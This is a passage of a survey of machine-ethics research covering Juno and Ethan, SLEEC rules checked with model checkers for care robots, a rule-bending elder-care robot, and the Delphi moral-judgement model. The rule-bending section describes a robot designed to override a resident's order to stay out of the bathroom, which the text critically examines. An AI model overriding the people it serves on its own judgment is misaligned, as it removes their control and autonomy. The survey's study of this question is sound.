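The labels also omit how likely a violation is and how bad it would be. Dennis and colleagues say they consider only whether a plan violates a concern, not to what degree. If turning right had a one-in-a-million chance of hitting the member of staff, and turning left was certain to wreck the aircraft and the lights, the agent would still turn left. It would also treat a field with one person in it the same as a field with fifty. Dennis and Fisher later listed severity and uncertainty among the problems designers of ethical reasoners don't yet know how to handle.

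Adding more ranks, such as a lower one for remote risks to people, would help, but somebody would have to decide where each new rank goes, because the policy has to put all its concerns in a single order, with ties allowed. This order lets the agent compare any two plans, but it is hard to get right. Dennis and colleagues treat damage to the aircraft as worse than damage to property in their general policy, but as less serious in the brake-failure policy. There may be a good reason for this, since broken runway lights could endanger the next aircraft to land, but the paper gives none, and no proof shows that the concrete ranks follow from the general ones.

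### Moving from one context to another

Ethan also needs to know which context it is in. Dennis and colleagues assumed that the designer knows all the contexts in advance and that the aircraft is in only one of them at a time. *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts* (Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues, 2021) notes that Ethan needs somebody to supply a ranking for each context, and that how this happens is left unexplained.

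They proposed attaching a guard and an update to each context. The guard is a logical formula that is true when the agent is in that context, and the update changes the agent's rules or numerical values to suit it. In one example, a smart home decides whether to switch off a light. Having the lights off always has a value of 1, because it saves electricity. Poor visibility has a value of −10 during the day and in the evening, but 0 at night, when people are asleep. In the evening, switching off the light gives 1 − 10 = −9, so the home leaves it on. The total is 1 at night, and also by day, when people can see without the light, so the home switches it off at both times.

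Dennis and colleagues built this into Juno, a BDI agent for smart homes. In each cycle, Juno takes in new information, resets its values to their defaults, applies the update for every context whose guard is true, works out which actions are permissible, and carries out one. They made a utilitarian version and a Kantian one, which may not use anyone merely as a means. The utilitarian version will switch on a games console to keep noisy children quiet while a parent watches television. The Kantian version won't, but it will switch on the console while the parent wraps Christmas presents, because then the children benefit too.

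Using a model checker, Dennis and colleagues proved that whenever either version believes there is a fire, it eventually tries to evacuate the house, whatever sequence of contexts it passes through. As in the case of the man on the floor, "eventually" sets no time limit. The researchers suggest repeating the check when users change the values, since a counterexample would show a family exactly which situation their change had made dangerous.

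The smart home that would not evacuate was another version of Juno, which followed the principle of double effect. *Specifying Agent Ethics* traces the problem to the light switch. People need the lights on to get out in the dark, but having them on has a value of −1 because it uses electricity, so the principle rules it out as a means to safety. The people who wrote these values hadn't foreseen this, even though everything was written out, and they couldn't agree on a fix.

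Juno handles changing contexts well if somebody has described them all beforehand, but it doesn't help an aircraft in a situation that nobody foresaw. In 2013 Dennis and colleagues had suggested that the aircraft could query a separate program representing its new surroundings to find out which outcomes would count as harm there, but they left this to future work.

Juno only partly solves the problem of overlapping contexts. It can be in several at once, but its designers must make sure no two of them set the same value differently. If the night context sets the value of being able to see to 0 and the fire context sets it to 20, they conflict whenever there is a fire at night, and a person has to decide which one takes priority.

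Ethan's ranks cause a further difficulty because they order concerns only within one context. Dennis and colleagues had given the example of two overlapping contexts that have the same mildest concern, but each assigns rank 2 to a concern that is missing from the other. Neither policy determines which of these two concerns is worse. Juno's consistency check would find no conflict, and if engineers merged the two lists in Juno's way, the agent would treat these concerns as equally serious although nobody had decided that they are.

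## Written rules and their exceptions in robots for dressing and elder care

Juno's designers had to decide in advance whether a fire takes priority over the night. Care robots need many smaller decisions like this because almost every rule about helping someone has exceptions. For example, a robot should do as its user asks, but perhaps it shouldn't open the curtains while the user is undressed. One group of researchers, many of them at the University of York, writes the exceptions into the rules and checks them with software before deployment. At University College Dublin, Rajitha Ramanayake and Vivek Nallur instead gave a simulated robot a few simple rules and let it break them when a collection of cases judged by experts supports doing so.

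### From a principle to a rule about curtains

Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022), in *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*, describe a procedure for writing "SLEEC rules", which cover social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms. According to *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026), these rules govern how a robot responds to conditions that come up while it works; they don't set its goals. Townsend and colleagues' example is a robot that helps people dress at home. It has cameras and voice recognition, can open and close the curtains, can call a support team, and gets readings from a smart watch that detects falls.

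The procedure has five stages:

1. Users, carers, lawyers, ethicists and engineers list the principles that matter for the job. Townsend and colleagues start from W. D. Ross's duties, as the Andersons did, and add others such as privacy. They don't rank them.
2. The group picks a concrete stand-in for each principle, such as the user's consent for autonomy, matches it to something the robot can do, and writes a preliminary rule.
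3. They look for other principles that the rule might harm.
4. Where principles conflict, they decide which one matters more in this setting.
5. They add an exception, called a defeater, and take the longer rule back to stage 3.

Under the preliminary rule, the robot opens the curtains when the user tells it to, which respects the user's autonomy. This could expose the user to the neighbours, so the group adds an exception. If the user is undressed, the robot keeps the curtains closed and explains why. But a refusal might upset the user badly, so the group adds a second exception under which the robot opens the curtains if the user is highly distressed. The second exception overrides the first, so the robot refuses only when the user is undressed and not highly distressed.

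Because every step is written down, readers can easily find something to disagree with. The robot is protecting the privacy of the same person who just asked it to open the curtains. Mr Novak, an invented user, may know that he is undressed and not care. Under this rule the robot opens the curtains only if he becomes highly distressed, which in effect teaches him to act distressed. A human carer would probably ask whether he wanted them open anyway, and the robot could do the same if that step were added to the rule.

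Townsend and colleagues also give a rule that the robot should close the curtains when dressing the user, unless they are on the third floor or above. On the fifth floor, the robot may leave the curtains open while it dresses Mr Novak. But if the curtains are already closed and he asks the robot to open them, it will refuse, because the exception about floors appears only in the rule about closing them. Whoever writes the rules has to repeat an exception in every rule it affects, and it's easy to miss one.

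"Highly distressed" is also a matter of degree, and somebody has to choose the cut-off. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) proposes writing SLEEC rules in fuzzy logic, which allows a statement to be partly true.

### Checking the rules against one another

A program can't check rules written in ordinary English, so Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements*, present a small formal language for them. A rule in this language looks like this:

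*when MealTime then InformUser within 10 minutes unless userOccupied then RemindLater*

Names that start with a capital letter are events, things that happen or that the robot does, and names that start with a small letter are measures, facts the robot can look up. A rule can have several "unless" clauses, and if more than one applies, the last one takes precedence. It can also have an "otherwise" clause for when the robot misses a deadline. A rule that forbids an action needs a time limit, because without one a single event could disable the action permanently. The lawyers, ethicists and other specialists who helped design the language strongly preferred "unless" to the programmer's if-then-else because it made rules with several exceptions easier to read.

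Software translates the rules into tock-CSP, a notation that describes a system by the sequences of events it can go through. An event called "tock" marks one unit of time passing. The model checker FDR can then search these sequences. Getir Yaman and colleagues chose tock-CSP because it supports both checking the rules against one another and checking a robot against the rules. They think first-order logic would readily support only checking the rules against one another, and temporal logic only checking the robot.

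Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, demonstrate the checks on ALMI, a project that built a prototype home robot for people with mild cognitive and physical impairments. The project developed its two tasks with potential users and carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona. The robot helps its user cook a simple pasta dish, and it calls for help after a fall or in a fire. The rule about mealtimes is one of three sample rules, and the other two are, in plain English:

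- **Smoke:** if the smoke alarm goes off, call emergency support within 2 minutes.
- **Fall:** if the user is on the floor, call emergency support within 4 minutes, unless the user doesn't assent. In that case, don't call for 4 minutes.

FDR searches for conflicts, which are pairs of rules that no robot could always obey together. It finds one here. Suppose the user falls at noon and says he doesn't want help, so the fall rule forbids a call until 12:04. If the smoke alarm goes off at 12:01, the smoke rule requires a call by 12:03. (In discussing this conflict, Calinescu and colleagues give the ban as three minutes, but the rule itself has four.)

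Their suggested repair is to shorten the ban to one minute. This removes the conflict because the robot can always wait out the ban and still call within two minutes of the alarm. But the repair is ethically odd. If the alarm sounds just after the user refuses help, the robot still has to wait almost a minute before reporting the fire, and when there is no fire, it may call against the user's wishes once the minute is up. An exception for smoke would have removed the conflict without shortening the ban, and either repair would pass FDR's check.

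FDR also checks for redundancy, where obeying one rule always means obeying another. In Getir Yaman and colleagues' running example, a firefighting drone has one rule to sound an alarm if its camera starts recording near a person, and another to do so within two seconds. A drone that obeys the second rule also obeys the first.

Because FDR compares rules in pairs, it can miss conflicts that take three. Consider these invented rules for a robot that watches over someone at night:

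- When the user goes to bed, switch on the night camera within one minute.
- When the camera comes on, announce this aloud within one minute.
- When the user goes to bed, make no announcements for thirty minutes.

The robot can obey any two of these, but not all three. If it had only the second and third to obey, for instance, it could leave the camera off.

In *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024) analyze the whole set of rules at once. They translate the rules into first-order logic and use a solver to check whether a suitable sequence of events exists. People also list "concerns", which are things that must never happen, and things that must remain possible. The solver then checks whether the rules fail to prevent any of the concerns or rule out anything that must remain possible.

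The second kind of check reveals a worse fault in the fall rule. An unconscious person can't assent, so the rule forbids the robot to call for help when the person needs it most. The rule treats assent as a yes-or-no fact and so doesn't distinguish refusing from not answering. Calinescu and colleagues add a new measure, userResponsive, and forbid the call only if the user is responsive and doesn't assent. The robot then needs a way to tell whether the user is responsive, such as asking "Are you okay?" and using a neural network to detect a response.

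The solver could find this fault only because someone had specified that the robot must be able to get help for an unresponsive person.

### Checking a robot design against the rules

Once the rules are in order, engineers can check a robot's design against them. They draw the design in RoboChart, a diagram language for robot control software, and a tool translates the diagram into tock-CSP. FDR then searches for a way the robot could break a rule.

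Calinescu and colleagues describe a design for ALMI whose engineers have accidentally let the robot finish its current task before it deals with an emergency. Checking this design against the fall rule produces a counterexample:

1. It is mealtime and the user isn't busy, so the robot tells him and goes to fetch the ingredients.
2. He falls.
3. Three minutes pass before the robot abandons the ingredients.
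4. Two more minutes pass, he assents, and the robot calls for help.

The robot took five minutes instead of four. A tester who never dropped the "user" while ingredients were being fetched would have missed this. Other tools can turn it into code, which makes a programmer less likely to introduce new mistakes by hand.

Calinescu and colleagues' description of the finished robot contains a slip that shows why this step matters. They plan to put the rules into the robot as runtime guardrails, which watch events and block forbidden actions. They say the guardrail for the repaired fall rule prevents a call unless the user assents or something more urgent, such as a smoke alarm, applies. Read literally, this would again leave an unconscious person on the floor, because it omits the condition about responsiveness. It also adds a sensible priority for smoke that the written rule lacks. This is probably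 just a loose summary, but a programmer who followed it would reintroduce the fault that the solver found.

Several projects provide evidence that the method works beyond such small examples. Getir Yaman and colleagues applied it to the firefighting drone and the dressing robot, using rules that lawyers and ethicists had helped to identify. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) presents a tool for the whole-ruleset checks, built from four components that its developers had found usable across nine case studies. They tried out its improved interface and explanations with four people from different disciplines. Ribeiro, Calinescu and Cavalcanti (2026), in *The SLEEC Framework for Normative Requirements Engineering*, use the dressing robot as a tutorial example of the entire process. The nine case studies are a good sign that people can write rules this way and that software can find mistakes in them, but showing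 that users of the resulting robots are treated better would take a trial in people's homes.

As with the earlier robots, the proofs assume the robot's readings are correct, although it has to infer measures such as distress from heart rate, facial expression and tone of voice. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023) shows how a robot can reason with SLEEC rules using standard logic solvers. It adds that somebody still needs to review the ethics of the whole system.

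### Do the exceptions ever end?

Anyone can think of more exceptions to the curtain rule. Townsend and colleagues mention that the robot could open the curtains for an undressed user at night if the lights are off. It should perhaps also open them if Mr Novak wants to wave to a neighbour for help, or if the window faces a blank wall. If the list has no end, the rule can never be complete, and a proof about the current version gives little assurance about situations that nobody has thought of yet.

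Townsend and colleagues accept that the list of exceptions has no end. They cite the philosopher John Horty, who doubts anyone could formulate a rule with all its qualifications, let alone learn it or reason with it. (Other philosophers, such as Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge, think a principle can cover all its exceptions in general terms.) Townsend and colleagues reply that they never aimed for a finished rule. A few principles can support an indefinite series of more specific rules, and their process lets people add exceptions as they discover them. The group should stop when it is reasonably obvious that nothing relevant remains to add, or when further work no longer increases their confidence in the rule.

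This is sensible advice for writing rules, and lawmakers do much the same, but it is less satisfactory as a basis for a guarantee. People can stop thinking of new exceptions long before they have found them all. The original fall rule looks reasonable, and a group might well have been confident in it. Calinescu and colleagues, who include Townsend, now list when a set of rules is "sufficient" as an open problem and call for formal criteria for when to stop.

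For any particular robot, though, the possible exceptions are limited, because an exception can refer only to facts that the robot can detect. If the dressing robot had ten yes-or-no measures, a patient group could in principle decide what it should do about the curtains in every combination of them. But the list of facts that people might wish the robot could detect is endless. Repairing the fall rule, for example, required a new measure as well as a new clause. If engineers can't supply such a measure, Calinescu and colleagues recommend cancelling the robot, and they count this as a good outcome.

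### A robot that bends its rules

In *Implementing Pro-social Rule Bending in an Elder-care Robot Environment*, Ramanayake and Nallur take a different approach to the same problem, borrowing the idea of pro-social rule bending from research on human workers, who sometimes break a rule because following it would hurt the people it is meant to serve. Their robot has rules with no written exceptions and uses past cases to decide when to break them.

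The simulated robot follows an elderly resident around the home and records daily activities, so that others can spot signs of cognitive decline. The resident goes into the bathroom and tells the robot not to follow. Bathroom visits last 10 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 5. If the resident doesn't come out, the robot can wait outside, go in, or go to its charging station.

At each step, the robot chooses like this:

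1. Its ordinary controller proposes several actions.
2. A rule checker marks the ones that break a rule. There are three rules: stay out of a forbidden room until the resident lifts the ban, move away when told to, and don't go to charge with more than 25% of the battery left.
3. Another module scores each action for the resident's autonomy and wellbeing and for the robot's availability, which depends mostly on its battery.
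4. An evaluator looks up the most similar cases in a collection that an experienced elder-care practitioner has validated. Each case records whether an action was acceptable and which intention lay behind it.
5. The evaluator also takes account of the robot's "character", a set of preferences between 1 and 10 that its owner can adjust. In the experiments, wellbeing had 9 and the other two values had 3 each.
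6. The robot carries out an action that the evaluator recommends, even if it breaks a rule.

The robot's adjustable character has something in common with virtue ethics, which judges conduct by the traits behind it. A care home could make the same robot give more weight to residents' autonomy by changing one number.

Ramanayake and Nallur compared this robot with one that always follows the three rules and with a utilitarian one that adds up the scores. Each step represents 30 seconds, and steps are counted from the start of the run.

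| Situation | Rule-following robot | Utilitarian robot | Rule-bending robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident comes out after 10 minutes | stays out | stays out | stays out |
| Resident never comes out | stays out | goes in at step 271 | goes in at step 43 |
| Resident comes out after 20 minutes | stays out | stays out | goes in at step 43 |
| Robot's battery is at 8% | goes to charge at step 26 | goes to charge at step 1 | goes to charge at step 26, returns later |
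| Resident has had three emergencies before | stays out | goes in at step 82 | goes in at step 23 |

When the resident never comes out, the rule-following robot waits forever and the utilitarian one waits more than two hours. The rule-bending robot goes in after about 20 minutes, which could save a life. It also goes in when the resident is merely slow, which Ramanayake and Nallur concede violates the resident's autonomy for no gain.

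No robot with these sensors could have avoided this, because it can't see through walls and so can't tell a slow resident from an unconscious one at step 43. The dilemma arises partly because the robot had only three options. It could have learned more by knocking and asking if everything was all right, as ALMI does after a fall, but that wasn't one of them.

The resident with past emergencies raises a harder question. The robot walked in before an average visit would have ended, although nothing had gone wrong so far. Ramanayake and Nallur count this as acting appropriately on the resident's history. A resident who fell three times last year might prefer to take the risk and be left alone in the bathroom. (They list this visit as lasting 10 minutes, which is hard to reconcile with the utilitarian robot going in at step 82.)

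The comparison is also biased toward the rule-bending robot, because the rule-following robot has no exceptions to its rules. Ramanayake and Nallur left those rules incomplete on purpose, to reflect how hard it is to foresee everything. But someone who had thought of this situation could write SLEEC rules that require the robot to ask if the resident is all right when a visit has lasted more than 15 minutes, and to go in if there is no answer. The experiment shows that bending rules works better than following rules without exceptions, but it doesn't compare bending rules with following rules that have written exceptions.

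The utilitarian rival has a different handicap, its scores. Obeying the resident scores 1 for autonomy and disobeying scores −0.7, while going in to check scores 0.7 for wellbeing, so the total for going in is 0. Wellbeing for staying out falls with time but never quite reaches −1, so the total for staying out is always above 0. (The score for availability is the same either way.) With these scores the utilitarian robot should never prefer to go in, and it probably went in at step 271 only because the difference had shrunk to almost nothing. If disobeying had scored −0.5, the robot would have gone in after about 33 minutes without seeing the resident. Its long wait therefore results from one number that the designers chose, and isn't good evidence against adding up consequences.

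### What each kind of exception allows people to prove

With SLEEC rules, engineers can prove before a robot is used that its design follows every rule, including any exceptions the rule states. Mr Novak's daughter can read in the rule when the robot would ignore his refusal of help after a fall, and a model checker can confirm that the design follows that rule.

For the rule-bending robot, the matching property would be that it never enters a room after the resident has forbidden it to. This property does not hold, because the designers intended the robot to break the rule sometimes. One could prove that the rule checker correctly marks every forbidden action, but the evaluator may recommend a marked action anyway.

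Proof is possible here, since the collection of cases is fixed while the robot runs and the lookup is an ordinary calculation, but it is hard to say what to prove. Even a modest property, that the robot agrees with the practitioner in any situation identical to a stored case, can fail. The lookup takes a weighted vote of the three nearest cases. A case at a distance of 0.2 or less has a weight of 5, and any other has a weight of 1 divided by its distance. Suppose an identical case has the verdict "stay out", and the other two, each at a distance of 0.3, have the verdict "go in". Their combined weight is 2 × 1/0.3 ≈ 6.7, which exceeds the identical case's weight of 5, so the lookup returns "go in". GenEth's principles avoid this because they always fit their training cases.

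This fault is easy to test for by feeding each stored case back to the robot. But adding a case later could change the outcome of votes in many other situations, and nobody could tell which ones by reading the new case. Adding an "unless" clause also means rerunning the checks, but the clause at least states when it applies.

In return, the cases cover more situations. The robot can reach a verdict from the three nearest cases however unusual the circumstances, whereas a written rule falls back on its default when nobody has foreseen an exception. This helped the resident who never came out. It would help less in a situation unlike anything in the collection, where the nearest cases may have little to do with the problem. The lookup as described sets no maximum distance beyond which the robot should stop trusting them.

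A designer could limit the damage by marking some rules as unbendable, such as one against physically restraining the resident, and proving that the evaluator never overrides them. The designer could also let the robot bend a rule only under stated conditions, for example after a visit has lasted 15 minutes and nobody has answered a knock, and prove that it keeps to those conditions. But the condition would then be a written exception, and the cases would only determine what happens when the exception applies.

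The cases may be more useful while people are still writing the rules. Designers could run the rule-bending robot through thousands of simulated visits, collect the cases where it broke a rule, and ask residents and carers which of these they approve of. The approved cases could become "unless" clauses, which the SLEEC tools could check like any others. This would add exceptions that the rule writers had missed, but only for situations included in the simulations.

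## Models trained on large collections of moral judgements

Delphi, a language model built at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, has no written rules. It learned from 1.7 million examples of moral judgement, whereas the rule-bending robot consults cases that one elder-care practitioner validated. Delphi gives a moral judgement on almost anything described in a sentence, from ignoring a phone call to mixing bleach with ammonia, even if no one anticipated the question.

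### The case against writing rules

Townsend and colleagues accept that the exceptions to a rule never end, but still write rules. Philosophers called moral particularists go further and hold that no set of principles fits every situation, because a fact that counts in favour of an action in one case can count against it in another. If a joke makes people laugh, that is usually a reason to tell it, but not if they are laughing at a patient's shaking hands. On this view, people learn to judge well by meeting many cases and getting a feel for them, which is roughly how a neural network learns.

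In a small-scale experiment in the 2000s, the philosopher Marcello Guarini trained a neural network to sort cases of killing and letting die into acceptable and unacceptable ones without giving it any principles. He concluded that some cases can be classified this way, but that revising one's verdicts on reflection probably involves principles.

The particularist argument against rules doesn't rule out a finite description of moral judgement. A trained network is a finite program, so if one ever matched a good person's judgement in every case, its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) would be such a description. Nobody could read the weights as moral principles, and a particularist could fairly reply that this was their point. But then the argument is only about what people can write down and read. That limit also matters for verification, because a proof needs a written statement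 of the property to be proved. If nobody can write down what moral behaviour is, nobody can prove that a machine behaves morally, however it was built. People can still prove narrower properties, such as that a robot calls a nurse after a fall.

Kai Spiekermann remarks that people have no complete moral code either. This favours training less than one might expect, since it is as good an excuse for a robot with incomplete rules as for a robot with none. Fisher and colleagues then suggest instead building machines that can reason, justify their moral choices and perhaps empathise. Delphi wouldn't qualify, because it gives answers like "it's rude" without reasons.

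### What Delphi learned from

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, give two reasons for training on examples. One is that AI systems couldn't apply abstract principles to complicated situations. When a lie would protect a loved one's feelings, for instance, the norm against lying conflicts with the norm against hurting people. This reason is weaker now that companies train language models on documents full of abstract principles. The other reason is that people haven't agreed on moral principles, and scientists shouldn't settle the matter by programming in their own. Jiang and colleagues take their alternative from the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 collecting many people's judgements about particular cases and looking for patterns in them.

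Jiang and colleagues call their collection the Commonsense Norm Bank. Most of it comes from an earlier dataset, Social Chemistry, for which crowdworkers read everyday situations and wrote short rules of thumb, such as that it's rude to run the blender at 5am. The situations came from an advice column, a set of short stories and two Reddit forums, one of them for people who want to know whether they behaved badly. Their software then converted each rule into several forms. For example, it used "It's okay to turn down trips you don't want to attend" as a statement to agree with, and replaced "okay" with "wrong" to make a statement to reject.

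Social Chemistry has about 292,000 rules of thumb, and the Norm Bank has about 1.45 million examples made from them, or roughly five for each rule. The figure of 1.7 million is therefore the number of training examples, and the number of separate human judgements is much smaller. The people who made those judgements were mostly educated, white and American.

Delphi is built on a version of T5, a Google language model with 11 billion weights, that researchers had already trained on common-sense questions. To judge whether a child may touch a socket with a coin, for example, a model must have learned something about electricity. Training on the Norm Bank took about 72 hours. The finished model takes a piece of text and returns a label (positive, negative or "discretionary") and a short phrase.

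Choosing the data also involved moral decisions. Jiang and colleagues wanted Delphi to answer less unjustly, so they included a dataset of social media posts that people had marked for racism, sexism and other prejudice. This was sensible, but it meant that scientists were deciding what is right. In the journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) admit that some such choices were unavoidable and claim only to have kept them to a minimum.

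### How often people accept its answers

Jiang and colleagues tested Delphi on questions that weren't in its training data. They showed each answer to three crowdworkers, asked whether it was plausible, and took the majority view. The majority found 91.2% of answers to open questions and 94.3% of answers to yes-or-no questions plausible. The headline result, 92.8% agreement with people, is the average of the two.

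"Plausible" is a lenient standard, because a reasonable person might accept either verdict on a disputed question. On open questions, Delphi's label matched the recorded one in 80.4% of cases, whereas always giving the most common label would have scored 40.6%. About two-thirds of its errors confused "positive" with "discretionary", and Jiang and colleagues say the distinction between them isn't clear-cut. Merging those two labels raises the score to 93.5%.

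Delphi reached most of its final accuracy with a small fraction of its training data. Jiang and colleagues report 86.9% accuracy after training on about 1,400 examples, or 0.1% of the training set, and 93.2% after training on all 1.4 million. Using a thousand times more moral judgements only roughly halved the errors, which suggests that the language model had learned much of what it needed from ordinary text before training on the Norm Bank.

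The stronger evidence for training comes from 259 situations that the researchers wrote by adding context that changes the verdict. For example, Delphi classifies killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. Delphi scored 88.7% on these situations, while the best result for GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, was 75.4%. When the added context shifted people's judgements, Delphi's always shifted in the same direction, and by the same amount in 74.5% of cases. Nobody wrote Delphi an exception for a child in danger, whereas a SLEEC rule about bears would need one, and a group of people would have to think of it.

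Jiang and colleagues also tested GPT-4, which scored 79.5% on the Norm Bank without being given any examples. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so we can't infer from this comparison how current models would do.

### The same question in other words

Jiang and colleagues are candid about what happens when somebody changes a detail that shouldn't matter:

| Question | Delphi's answer | Slightly changed question | Delphi's answer |
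|---|---|---|---|
| practising drums at 12:15pm | okay | practising drums at 12:30pm | rude |
| torturing a cat in secret | cruel | torturing a cat if others don't see it | okay |
| performing genocide | wrong | performing genocide if it creates jobs | okay |

The model rated killing a bear as wrong, but not if the bear was ugly. Users of the public website soon found many more such answers, some of them racist or sexist. According to the Carnegie Council, the site added a disclaimer within days, and later a set of terms with three boxes to tick. In the Council's own example, the model rated spending $15 on Christmas presents for one's children as "reasonable", $15,000 and $15 million as "okay", and $15 billion as "wasteful". These verdicts run in a consistent direction, but the point at which spending becomes wasteful is implausibly high.

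A written rule can be just as arbitrary. Somebody could program a robot to allow drumming until 12:20 and forbid it afterwards, but a reader could see the 12:20 in the rule, object to it and change it. Delphi contains no such number. All its verdicts come from the same billions of weights, and nothing in its training forces it to answer two phrasings of one question the same way.

Accuracy scores on single questions don't fully show how inconsistently a model judges similar situations. ETHICS, a test collection by other researchers, has one set of questions about justice and another about duties. Both come in groups of four that differ by small edits, and a model gets credit only if it answers all four correctly. After extra training on 100 examples of each kind, Delphi scored 55.6% on justice and 49.6% on duties. On a harder version, the scores fell to 43.3% and 31.0%. Such scores are compatible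 with much higher accuracy on single questions. If a model answers 84% of single questions correctly and its errors are independent, it will get all four right about half the time (0.84⁴ ≈ 0.50). But a robot in someone's home will meet slightly different versions of the same situation every day, so the group score is a better guide to how it would behave.

### Checking 8,094 sentences about human rights

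Jiang and colleagues ran one test that resembles an exhaustive check. They combined each of 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 descriptions of people, which gave 8,094 sentences such as "poor people have the right to own property". Whenever Delphi disagreed with a sentence, they counted it as a sign of bias.

Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of the sentences, or about 105. It made no errors for groups defined by gender or sexual orientation, but its error rate for groups defined by wealth or class was 6.07%. When the researchers changed "have the right" to "should have the right" and reran the test, only about 15 errors remained. Some of the original errors may therefore reflect the world as it is, where poor people often don't get what they have a right to.

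They also trained an improved version, Delphi+, on 78,131 questions from the public website, many of them about race, gender and other identities, with answers corrected by crowdworkers. Its errors on the original sentences fell to 0.68%, but for religious groups they rose from 0.22% to 0.44%. That increase amounts to perhaps one or two sentences and may be chance, but it illustrates a problem with repairing a trained model. The correction goes into the same weights as everything else, so the engineers have to test everything again to learn what else has changed. The effects are much easier to work out when a programmer moves an instruction to the top of a list of four.

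The Andersons' three-clause principle can also be checked completely, because its only possible inputs are 45 profiles. Delphi accepts any English text up to about a page long. Checking 8,094 sentences establishes only how it answers those sentences, and as the second run showed, adding one word to each can change the result. Researchers can prove some properties of neural networks, but to prove that Delphi never denies anyone a human right, they would first have to define every way of saying that a person has one.

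### What people say and what is right

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, start their critique of Delphi with its training. The details weren't public, so they assume the usual objective, which is to choose the weights that maximise

log p(j₁ | s₁) + log p(j₂ | s₂) + … + log p(j_N | s_N)

Here, s is a description of a situation, j is the judgement a person gave, and p(j | s) is the probability the model assigns to that judgement. Training rewards the model for predicting the recorded judgement. A model that did this perfectly would reproduce the spread of answers from a poll of the same people, and there is no reason to expect it to do more.

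Talat and colleagues also point out that many of Delphi's answers aren't moral judgements. Delphi labels drinking soy milk with a soy allergy as bad, which is medical advice. Its answer to "drinking coffee if you're Mormon" is "you shouldn't", which is a religious rule. "Should I do my homework?" may be a question about what I want, what I'm trying to achieve or what the rules are, and they argue that only the last of these could be an ethical question. A care robot needs to distinguish between these kinds of question. If a patient refuses a tablet, the medical question of whether it would help him is separate from the moral question of whether to override him, a distinction the Andersons make by scoring benefit and autonomy separately.

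Kim, Hooker and Donaldson made a more general objection in *Taking Principles Seriously* (2021), published some months before Delphi appeared. They rely on the philosophical claim that no statement about what ought to be follows from facts alone. The fact that many people behave in racist ways implies nothing about how anyone should behave. Their example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016 and soon repeated their racist and misogynistic remarks.

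Kim and colleagues accept that the argument would be valid with the added premise that machines ought to share our values, whatever these are, but they ask what could justify that premise. Removing biased people from the data doesn't solve the problem, because much prejudice is unconscious. Asking professional ethicists doesn't solve it either, as Hooker and Kim had already argued against the Andersons. A designer can't use the trained model to decide which of its training data to trust, since that would be circular, so some moral principle has to come from outside the data.

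In a revised version of their preprint, Jiang and colleagues reply to Talat and colleagues. The reply also applies to Kim and colleagues, whom they don't answer by name. They say Delphi describes moral opinion and doesn't prescribe anything. Similarly, the World Values Survey has reported people's moral views since 1981, and reporting those views doesn't mean its organisers endorse them. Jiang and colleagues add that Delphi should not be an authority on ethics or a source of moral advice.

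The comparison with a survey is weak because Delphi's answers don't look like survey results. A survey might report that 60% of people in a country disapprove of something, whereas Delphi just answers "it's wrong", without mentioning the other 40% or who was asked. Calling Delphi descriptive also doesn't fit the uses that Jiang and colleagues recommend. In one experiment, another model proposed five ways to continue a story, and the program subtracted Delphi's score for "negative" from its score for "positive" and normally kept the sentence with the highest result. Readers found these stories kinder and fairer than the ones written without Delphi. But a program that picks the option with the best score is using Delphi's predictions as a norm, whatever its designers call them. If a robot chose its actions this way, calling the model descriptive would not change how the robot treated people.

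Talat and colleagues also object that good data about moral opinion should include conflicting judgements, while a system that gives moral verdicts must not contradict itself. Jiang and colleagues have a better answer to this. Moral philosophers regularly start from conflicting intuitions and work towards consistent principles, so conflicting inputs needn't lead to conflicting outputs. Jiang and colleagues concede that Delphi doesn't resolve conflicts the way philosophers do, and the examples of the drums and the cat confirm this.

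They also compare moral judgement to guessing the number of marbles in a jar, where the average of many guesses can be close to the truth although most of the guesses are wrong. They offer this only as an argument that a believer in objective moral truth could make. Averaging helps when people's errors cancel out. If most people share a prejudice, the average will reflect it, and Jiang and colleagues found this kind of error in their own tests of Delphi.

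Written rules have the same problem, because the people who write SLEEC rules consult their intuitions, as did the ethicists who trained GenEth. But Mr Novak's daughter can at least dispute the rule about the curtains, which would be hard if it were encoded in 11 billion weights.

### Adding principles to what Delphi learned

Both sides of this dispute propose hybrids. Kim and colleagues want philosophy to supply the moral principles, stated in formal logic, and machine learning to supply only the facts. In their scheme, every plan has the form "if the facts are such-and-such, do A". Applying a principle to a plan produces a test proposition, and the plan is ethical only if that proposition is true.

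Suppose a care robot gets a reluctant patient to swallow a tablet by telling him it's a sweet. One of Kim and colleagues' principles, universalising, requires roughly that a plan would still work if everyone with the same reasons adopted it. The test proposition could be that patients would still believe care robots if all such robots lied in this way. That is a factual question, and a model trained on data about people's trust in robots might help to answer it. The claim that the answer matters morally would come from the principle, not the data. One could prove that the robot rejects any plan whose test proposition it classifies as false. But Kim and colleagues don't defend their choice of principles in the paper, so where the "ought" comes from remains a question for philosophers.

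Jiang and colleagues built their own hybrid around Delphi. Given "mass genocide for the greater good", it works like this:

1. It rewords the sentence and splits it into parts, such as "mass genocide" and "achieve a greater good".
2. It collects Delphi's verdict on each version and part.
3. It adds verdicts from ten written rules by the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill", using another language model to infer what the event would involve.
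4. It marks the verdicts that contradict each other, and a solver works out which ones to discard to get the most consistent set.

The hybrid, which combines Delphi with a graph of verdicts, was 3.7% more accurate than Delphi alone on provocative questions from the public website, but 2% less accurate on the Norm Bank. People can also use the graph to trace where a judgement came from, which they can't do with Delphi alone.

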